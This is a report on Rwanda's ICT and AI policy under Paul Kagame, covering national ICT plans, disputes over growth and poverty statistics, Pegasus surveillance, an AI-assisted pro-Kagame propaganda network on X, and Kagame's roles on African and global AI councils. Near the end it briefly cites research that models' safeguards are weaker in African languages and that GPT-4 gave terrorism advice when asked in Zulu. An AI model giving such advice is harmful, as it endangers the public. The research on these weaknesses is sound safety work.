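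Kagame had said in 2005 that the second plan (2006 to 2010) would emphasise building an ICT industry, but it concentrated on infrastructure. By the end of the plan, Rwanda had more than 2,300 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, links to the undersea cables at Mombasa and Dar es Salaam, and a national data centre. Mobile subscriptions had risen from 42,000 in 2000 to about 3.5 million, and internet subscriptions from 1,200 to 493,900, according to the next five-year plan, the Government of Rwanda's *National ICT Strategy and Plan NICI*. Yet only 5.3 percent of Rwandans were online in 2010, about half the African average, and 13 percent had electricity. The government's own reviewers blamed weak coordination and monitoring, and found that nobody felt responsible for many of the projects.

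The third plan (2011 to 2015) focused on services, with shorter projects that officials could adjust as technology changed. In 2015 the government opened Irembo, a website where people can apply for birth certificates, driving tests and other official documents. Many applicants no longer had to spend a day travelling and then queue. But many others had no suitable device or did not know how to use the site, and paid an agent to fill in the forms.

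Under the Smart Rwanda plan (2016 to 2020), the government set out to use technology to create jobs, transform the economy and make itself more accountable. By 2018 a fast 4G mobile network covered more than 90 percent of the population. The government had built it with the South Korean company KT and given their joint venture a monopoly on selling 4G capacity to the phone companies. This got the network built quickly, but it kept prices high and few people used it. The government ended the monopoly with a new broadband policy in 2022, and the largest phone company, MTN, launched its own 4G service the next year.

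The industry that the last plan was supposed to build stayed small. In 2020, information and communication made up roughly 2 percent of the economy, and more than half of Rwandan workers still farmed.

### From national plan to diplomatic role

Rwanda had a national ICT plan when most African governments did not. In 2007 it was the only country in sub-Saharan Africa on its second plan, and the Economic Commission for Africa cited it as a model. Kagame was by then making the case for ICT abroad, telling a conference in Accra that Africa trailed the world in income, telephone lines, literacy and life expectancy, and that it had to grasp what ICT could do about this (Kagame, 2005, in *Access*).

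In October 2007 Kigali hosted the Connect Africa summit, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunication agency, organised with the African Union, the World Bank and others. Participants announced $55 billion of investment, mostly from mobile phone companies, which had commercial reasons to expand anyway. For Kagame the more lasting gain was his relationship with the ITU and its head, Hamadoun Touré. At the agency's council in Geneva the following year, he praised Touré's leadership (Kagame (2008), *High-Level Segment (HLS) of Council 2008*).

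The ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, set up the Broadband Commission in 2010 and chose Kagame and the Mexican telecoms billionaire Carlos Slim as co-chairs. The commission brings together company heads, ministers and officials. It publishes targets for the price and spread of internet access but cannot force governments or companies to meet them.

In October 2013 Kagame hosted the Transform Africa summit in Kigali, where seven African presidents signed the Smart Africa Manifesto. They promised to put ICT at the centre of their development plans, widen access to broadband, use technology to make government more open, and let private companies lead. African Union leaders endorsed the manifesto in January 2014. It led to the Smart Africa alliance, which has about 40 member states and a secretariat in Kigali. Kagame chairs the alliance's board, which created the Africa AI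 Council in 2025.

Smart Africa cannot bind its members. Rwanda's trade and population give it little influence, but it could set the agenda in Smart Africa by being organised and by hosting. In June 2022 Kigali also hosted the ITU's development conference, which Kagame (2022) called "the first ever in Africa" in *Opening address of H.E. Paul Kagame, President of the Republic of Rwanda*.

### What Vision 2020 achieved

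The government raised most of its goals in 2012, partly because several were already within reach and partly because the World Bank's threshold for a middle-income country had changed. The government's *Rwanda Vision 2020* (2012) lists the new figures.

| Measure | Around 2000 | Original goal for 2020 | Goal set in 2012 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $290 | $900 | $1,240 | About $800 in 2020 |
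| Below the poverty line | 64% | 30% | 20% | 38% in 2017, the last survey before the deadline |
| With electricity | 6% | 35% | 70% | About half in 2020 |
| Life expectancy | 49 years | 55 years | 66 years | About 67 years in 2020 |

Rwanda missed both income goals. The pandemic shrank the economy by about 3 percent in 2020, but that does not explain the miss, since income per person was about the same in 2019. Rwanda is still in the low-income group. Togo was the only country to leave it in July 2026, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026).

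Rwanda fell short of its own targets but did well by other measures. The economy grew by around 7 percent a year for two decades, and income per person roughly tripled. Deaths of children under five fell from 196 per thousand births in the 2000 survey to 45 in the 2019–20 survey. The economy grew by 10.6 percent in the year to June 2026, according to *Rwanda's Economy Grew 10.6% in 2025/26* (Diarra, 2026), though inflation had reached 15.7 percent by August. Industry, the stage of development that Rwanda had hoped to skip, led the expansion with growth of 16 percent.

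The government's next programme, Vision 2050, aims for a GDP of $4,036 per person by 2035. The South African research institute ISS forecasts that Rwanda would reach $3,544 by then on present trends.

Far more Rwandans live within network coverage than use the internet. The ITU estimated that about a third of them were online in 2023, a little below the African average. That is almost exactly the 35 percent target that Kagame's Broadband Commission set for the least developed countries by 2025. Official counts of internet subscriptions are much higher because one person can hold several SIM cards.

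Cost and a lack of devices limit internet use more than coverage does. In the 2016–17 household survey, about two thirds of households had a mobile phone, often a basic one, and only about 3 percent had a computer. By the 2022 census, 78 percent had a phone. In December 2019, Kagame pledged 1,500 smartphones to a campaign that asked companies and individuals to donate them to poor families. Electricity has spread faster, reaching about 72 percent of households by 2024, including those with small solar systems.

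Schools may matter more than any of this to a knowledge economy. Evaluators at the World Bank Group found that learning in basic education "clearly lagged" throughout the period they studied. Rwanda got children into school and put laptops in some classrooms, but pupils did not learn as much as the plans required.

### Can the numbers be trusted?

David Himbara headed the strategy unit in Kagame's office before leaving Rwanda in 2010, and has since become the best-known critic of the country's economic record. He argues that aid and public spending produced most of the growth, that companies owned by the RPF crowd out private investors, and that officials embellish the statistics. He also says that new buildings in Kigali obscure how much less the countryside has changed. He knows the system from having worked in it, but as an exiled opponent he has a strong motive to see the worst in it.

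The charge about aid has some support. DALFA, Victoire Ingabire's party, made a similar case in *Rwanda vision 2020 development programme scrutiny Executive summary* (2020), which calculates that foreign aid paid for nearly 60 percent of investment and that private investors contributed little. DALFA is no more neutral than Himbara, but it concedes that income per person had risen by 70 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the progress was an illusion.

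In the foreword to the revised Vision 2020, Kagame wrote that "the results speak for themselves". He counted 12 of the 47 original goals as met by 2012. Officials also liked to cite the World Bank's ranking of countries by ease of doing business, in which Rwanda rose from 143rd to 67th in one year. Real reforms, including online company registration, produced that rise. But the ranking has lost much of its authority because the World Bank abandoned it in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several other countries.

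In 2015 Rwanda's statistics institute announced that poverty had fallen from 44.9 percent to 39.1 percent in three years. A poverty line is the cost of a basket of food and other basic goods, and anyone who cannot afford the basket counts as poor. To compare two surveys, statisticians have to keep the basket the same and adjust its cost for inflation, but the institute had changed the basket between the two surveys. The Belgian scholar Filip Reyntjens objected that the new basket was cheaper and that poverty would have risen by about six points with the old one.

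The institute then published a consistent comparison, which still showed a fall in poverty. The dispute was then about inflation. Poverty had fallen if prices for poor families rose as slowly as the institute assumed. If prices rose faster, some families it counted as having escaped poverty were still poor, because their money bought less. Researchers writing for ROAPE calculated that poverty had increased, and in 2019 the Financial Times reached the same conclusion from the survey data. The institute defended its method, and World Bank economists who reworked the figures also found a decline.

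Charlier acknowledges "some controversy" over Rwanda's performance on both growth and poverty in *How to support countries that aspire to middle-income status*, written for the World Bank's own evaluators. The dispute is unresolved, but it concerns a few years in the early 2010s. The long improvement in living conditions is hard to doubt, because separate surveys show a fall in child deaths too large to be explained by the choice of baskets and price indices. The latest household survey put poverty at 27.4 percent in 2024, down from 39.8 percent in 2017, after the institute revised its method again.

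### Pegasus and internet freedom

Information technology also gives a state ways to monitor its citizens. In July 2021 Amnesty International and a group of news organisations led by Forbidden Stories, a journalists' network in Paris, reported on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. They believed that clients of the Israeli company NSO Group had selected the numbers for possible attack with Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone and can read its messages and switch on its microphone. They attributed the selection of more than 3,500 of the numbers to Rwanda. The list included South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, and senior Ugandan and Burundian officials.

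A number on the list does not prove that anyone attacked the phone, and NSO denied that it was a list of targets. The evidence is stronger for Carine Kanimba, who was campaigning for the release of her adoptive father, Paul Rusesabagina. Amnesty's technicians examined her phone and found that Pegasus had infected it repeatedly from January 2021, including around the time of a meeting with Belgium's foreign minister. Two years earlier, several Rwandan exiles had been among the 1,400 people whom WhatsApp warned of a Pegasus attack.

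Rwanda's foreign minister, Vincent Biruta, said that the country did not use Pegasus and lacked the technical ability to do so. In November 2019, Kagame had told reporters that he would have liked to have the technology but that it was too expensive, and that Rwanda, like other countries, gathered intelligence on its enemies by other means. Forensic traces can show that Pegasus was on a phone but seldom who paid for it. In Kanimba's case, though, it is difficult to think of another government that would have been so interested in her during her father's trial.

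People in Rwanda also risk prison for what they publish openly. In 2021 a court sentenced Yvonne Idamange, who had attacked the government in YouTube videos, to 15 years for inciting unrest and other offences. Dieudonné Niyonsenga, who had reported on his YouTube channel about abuses by soldiers during the pandemic lockdown, received seven years, officially for forgery and impersonating a journalist. The American organisation Freedom House rated Rwanda's internet "not free" in 2025, citing blocked websites, surveillance and prosecutions for online posts.

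## From internet access to artificial intelligence: 2018 to 2026

Rwanda's 4G network covered most of the population by 2018. In 2020 Kagame set up a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali to work on artificial intelligence (AI), machine learning and the rules for handling data, according to VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024). The centre belongs to a network run by the World Economic Forum. In 2023 the government adopted a National AI Policy, which aims to make Rwanda a continental hub for responsible AI by training people, improving data systems and getting public bodies and companies to use the technology.

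### An agency and its partners

On 8 June 2026 a cabinet meeting chaired by Kagame approved a National AI Agency, according to allAfrica's *Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026). On 27 October he appointed three senior officials to it. Olivier Twagirayezu, the chief operations officer, had spent five years at the Smart Africa alliance. Jessica Ingabire, the chief delivery officer, had worked as an analyst in Kagame's office. Robert Kayinamura took charge of strategy and partnerships.

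The agency's job is to attract investment, build an AI industry and bring AI into government, but its mandate also covers ethics and safety, as allAfrica's *National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026) reports. These tasks can conflict, because an agency that has to spread AI quickly has little reason to hold a product back.

Much of the money and technology comes from abroad. The Gates Foundation and other partners have put about 25 billion Rwandan francs, roughly $17 million, into the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which Twagirayezu ran before joining the agency. The hub supports tools that forecast demand for medical supplies, help diagnose problems in pregnancy and assess what pupils have learned. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced that the company and the Gates Foundation were committing $50 million in funding and technology to reach 1,000 African clinics and their communities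 by 2028, starting with a pilot in Rwanda.

A month later Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum with the government (Anthropic, 2026). The company agreed to support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce deaths from malaria and childbirth, and to let government developers use its Claude models. The memorandum builds on a 2025 education partnership.

Both announcements set out plans, not results. When Bill Gates visited Rwanda in July 2026, he toured a new health centre and learned about electronic records for community health workers. allAfrica's *Kagame, Gates Discuss Cooperation in Health, AI, Agriculture* (2026) describes the visit but does not give the number of clinics using the new AI tools. The government's own Health Intelligence Centre is further along. It opened in April 2025 and collects data from community health workers, health centres and hospitals,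 and Kagame says it uses AI to predict disease outbreaks. He has not said in his speeches how often the predictions are right.

### What Kagame asks for

Kagame told the Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted on 3 and 4 April 2025, that the continent must not be "left behind, once again playing catch-up" in AI, according to the text on his website. He asked for investment in fast internet, reliable power and the training of African data scientists, engineers and cybersecurity experts. He also wanted faster continental integration, so that countries could harmonise their AI rules and raise money together. Entrepreneurs had told him how hard it was to expand, and he blamed much of the difficulty on differences between national regulations.

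In Geneva on 8 July 2026, Kagame again asked for infrastructure and skills, but this time he counted computing power as infrastructure. He now asked for accountability instead of integration, saying that the institutions governing AI should "build trust and transparency, not further divide us", according to his website.

Much of this argument dates from the ICT years. In 1998 Kagame said that knowledge should no longer belong to a few, and he later complained in Kigali that a few countries dominated the development of technology. The ICT policy of 2000 warned that Rwanda would fall further behind if it did not try, and he now says the same about Africa and AI. He told the Geneva audience that Africans were "no longer satisfied to be passive consumers of technology". Rwanda's planners had the same aim and wanted the country to make and sell technology by 2020, but the industry stayed small.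 The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic will mostly let Rwandans use models built abroad.

Kagame's request for common AI rules is newer and, unlike Rwanda's own ICT plans, depends on other countries' cooperation. He has also paid more attention to what the technology is for. At the Transform Africa Summit in Guinea in 2025, he said success would depend partly on "which problems we choose to apply it to". In the same passage, published on his website, he said AI was expected to contribute 5 percent to Rwanda's GDP, but did not say by when.

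### Whether access should come first

In Kigali, Kagame had said that Africa should "go back to the drawing board" and build a strong foundation for connectivity. In Geneva, he said that closing the connectivity gap had always been the top priority, "But now, we have to pivot." This was only a partial change, because his first request still included connectivity and energy. He wants governments to keep extending networks but to invest in AI before everyone is online.

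Jane Munga, a technology policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) that an AI industry will falter without connectivity and electricity. Only 36 percent of Africans use the internet, and 53 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. Africa also has less than 1 percent of the world's data centre capacity, and only one in twenty of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need.

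Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist who attended the Kigali summit, argues that governments should not let excitement about AI distract them from basic needs. Power stations, networks and schools would improve people's lives even if AI disappointed, she writes in a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank (*AI is not Africa’s savior*, Okolo, 2025). Her argument holds however good AI becomes, because a clinic without electricity cannot run even the best model.

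But some uses of AI don't need the public to be online. The Health Intelligence Centre works with data from clinics and health workers, so it can help patients who have never used the internet. A tutoring or farming service on people's own phones can't help those who are offline, as most Rwandans still are. Okolo recommends smaller models that can run on phones where computing power is scarce. That would make such services cheaper, though people would still need a suitable phone and a way to charge it. Kagame's pivot therefore makes more sense for AI inside hospitals and ministries than for services that Rwandans would use themselves.

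### His warnings about AI

Kagame's warnings about AI are brief. In Kigali he said that much about it remained uncertain, "especially regarding privacy and safety". In both Kigali and Geneva he complained about rivalry between powers, and in Geneva he said it was diverting attention from AI's uses in development. He also acknowledged there that many questions about AI had no answers yet, but said "we must remain optimistic".

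In the two speeches and the published passage from Guinea, Kagame does not mention loss of human control over AI or limits on the most capable models. He may still have opinions on these subjects.

He ended the Kigali speech with a stronger warning. He said people should direct AI and not let it drive their politics or diplomacy, because relying on it too much in politics would be dangerous and might lead to "terrible things". He did not explain what kind of use he meant. Less than a year earlier, American researchers had found people using AI in Rwandan politics on his behalf.

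### The pro-Kagame network on X

In May 2024 Forbidden Stories and its partners published *Rwanda Classified*, an investigation that covered, among other subjects, the suspicious death of the Rwandan journalist John Williams Ntwali. Posts attacking the investigation soon flooded X, formerly Twitter. In *Old Despots, New Tricks*, Wack, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub traced many of them to a coordinated network.

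They looked for accounts that used the same hashtags and posted similar or identical messages at almost the same time. They found at least 464, which had posted more than 650,000 messages since January. According to VOA, 52 percent of the content was about the conflict in Congo, 16 percent targeted Kagame's critics, and the rest praised his achievements. As the July election approached, some of the accounts began to promote his candidacy.

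The operators accidentally revealed their use of AI when some posts included the instructions typed into ChatGPT or the start of its reply. Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024) reports that one post began "Sure, here are 50 content ideas for thanking RPF Inkotanyi", another name for Kagame's party. Hundreds of other posts made the same point in slightly different words.

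In *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (The Conversation, 2024), Morgan Wack explains that most earlier networks of this kind copied text word for word, which made them easier to detect. ChatGPT could write many versions of a message in seconds. But the figure of 650,000 covers everything the accounts posted, including what AI didn't write.

The evidence on who ran the network is weaker. Most messages went out during working hours, with fewer at weekends, which suggests that people posted them as part of their jobs but does not show who employed them. The Media Forensics Hub's *Hub Reports* page calls the campaign "RPF-aligned", and the evidence does not support a stronger claim, but VOA and Forbidden Stories attributed the campaign to Kagame's government.

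Following up on the Clemson findings, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that had produced election posts, then banned the new accounts that replaced them. It traced the activity to individuals in Rwanda but did not say whom they worked for (*Rwandan election content*, 2024). Together the two investigations show an organised campaign for Kagame, run at least partly from Rwanda, but not that he or his office ordered it.

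OpenAI found no posts from the network with more than nine likes, replies or shares, though the campaign's hashtags sometimes appeared among the ten most popular in Rwanda. The network may have had more success in drowning out criticism, which posts can do without being liked. In the days after *Rwanda Classified* came out, the 464 accounts produced 44 percent of all posts with its hashtag, according to a follow-up article for Forbidden Stories (Hervada, 2025). Wack told Hervada that the apparent aim was to discredit the investigation and make its findings harder to find.

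The government denied the allegations in *Rwanda Classified*, and The Elephant, a Kenyan magazine, found more than a dozen articles in Rwandan media dismissing them. The government does not appear to have replied to the Clemson study. The network was still active in February 2025, when one account posted 40 messages in 11 minutes calling for sanctions on Congo. Two months later Kagame warned about AI in politics without mentioning any of this. The warning was reasonable, but it would have carried more weight if he had told his own supporters to stop.

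### The Kigali declaration and its fund

The Kigali summit ended with an Africa Declaration on AI. The text, reprinted in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists 52 countries as signatories, along with the African Union and Smart Africa. Okolo counted 49 countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had just lost its two largest eastern cities to M23, is not on the list.

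The ministers and officials who signed took up most of Kagame's requests. They promised to train AI specialists, build computing centres in every region and coordinate their rules, but made no commitment on the power supply he had asked for. They also promised to share data sets and favour African suppliers. To pay for this, they announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would combine public, private and charitable money, but did not say how much each contributor would pay or when.

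In September 2025, Munga and Quansah wrote in *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* that details of the fund had "yet to emerge". In July 2026, Munga wrote that it had still not taken off. The Carnegie Endowment has helped Smart Africa plan the new Africa AI Council, so she is not a hostile critic.

African governments have little money to spare. Their public debt averaged 66 percent of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026).

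Investors have promised money for separate projects. At the time of the summit, the African company Cassava Technologies said it would invest up to $720 million in AI data centres with the American chip maker Nvidia. These would serve Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa, but not Rwanda. iAfrica reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have launched a $10 billion initiative. The East African Community has adopted a declaration in Kigali on its own regional fund.

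Cassava's investment would come to little more than 1 percent of the $60 billion. Yet Munga and Quansah also cite estimates that the continent needs more than $7 billion to make up its shortages of data, computing power and skills. If the true cost is close to $7 billion, a much smaller fund could achieve most of what the declaration promises, and governments might find it easier to pay for.

Okolo thought the summit was important because it put African views at the centre of an international AI meeting, but she objected to exaggerated claims she heard there. A report handed out at a session sponsored by Google and others claimed that AI was "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". She calls this technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems, and points out that technology companies hope to sell AI to African governments. Kagame was more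 restrained in his speech, spending more time on cables, power and training than on what AI might achieve.

She also noticed that few European and North American development agencies had come, though some were among the donors the fund most needed. She attributed their absence to Rwanda's conflict with Congo. That is plausible, since Goma had fallen just over two months earlier and Western governments were pressing Rwanda to withdraw its troops. But it was her own impression, and the United States was dismantling its aid agency that spring, which may also explain some of the absences.

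### The Africa AI Council

The Africa AI Council also started late. Its organisers announced it in Rabat in February 2025 and planned to present its 15 members at the Kigali summit, according to TechAfrica News (2025). The summit only endorsed the idea, and Smart Africa's board, chaired by Kagame, formally established the council that November, according to 35Nord's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The council has seven ministers, including Rwanda's Paula Ingabire, and eight independent members from organisations such as the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google, Biometric Update reports.

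The Africa AI Council first met in person in March 2026, alongside a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. A Smart Africa official spoke afterwards of progress on coordinated policies, training and partnerships, but *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) mentions no specific decision.

In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) had already proposed that the council gather experts to agree on a common position on AI risks, then set up a permanent team to check models used on the continent. In African languages, language models make more false claims than they do in English, and users can get around their safeguards more easily. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu.

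Most African countries would need a year or more to build the expertise to deal with such problems, so a shared team would be faster and cheaper. It would also be a practical response to the uncertainty about safety that Kagame described in Kigali. But the three researchers expected the council to focus on innovation and avoid heavy regulation, and Wolfenden mentions no such team in describing the Barcelona meeting.

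### A commission without powers

Kagame's newest international post is co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched in Geneva in July 2026. He shares the role with Marc Benioff, head of the American software company Salesforce. The commission has 44 founding members, including the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, according to allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026). ITWeb Africa's *Kagame co-chairs global AI commission* (2026) reports that leaders from Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Google also belong to it.

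Benioff said at the launch that the commission "is not a regulatory body" but "a conversation", as quoted in KT Press' *‘I Thought I Needed a Break’*. It therefore cannot enforce the accountability that Kagame asked for in Geneva, and several of its members run companies that would be held to account. It can still bring those companies together with governments that want their help. Kagame said that neither the public nor the private sector could deliver the benefits of AI alone.

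The model is the Broadband Commission, which Kagame had co-chaired since 2010. He said that it "actually delivered results", because connectivity had grown on every continent. Connectivity did grow, but that alone does not show what the commission contributed. Munga credits it with starting lasting projects, such as a programme to connect schools to the internet, but notes that it missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online.

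The new commission also competes with a UN dialogue on AI governance, a UN scientific panel on AI and an ITU forum on digital cooperation, which all met in Geneva that month with similar agendas. Munga suggests that the commission could turn the scientific panel's findings into practical advice and use its business members to raise private money for AI in developing countries. Kagame could start raising money now, since some of the world's richest companies belong to his commission and the Africa AI Fund still needs investors.
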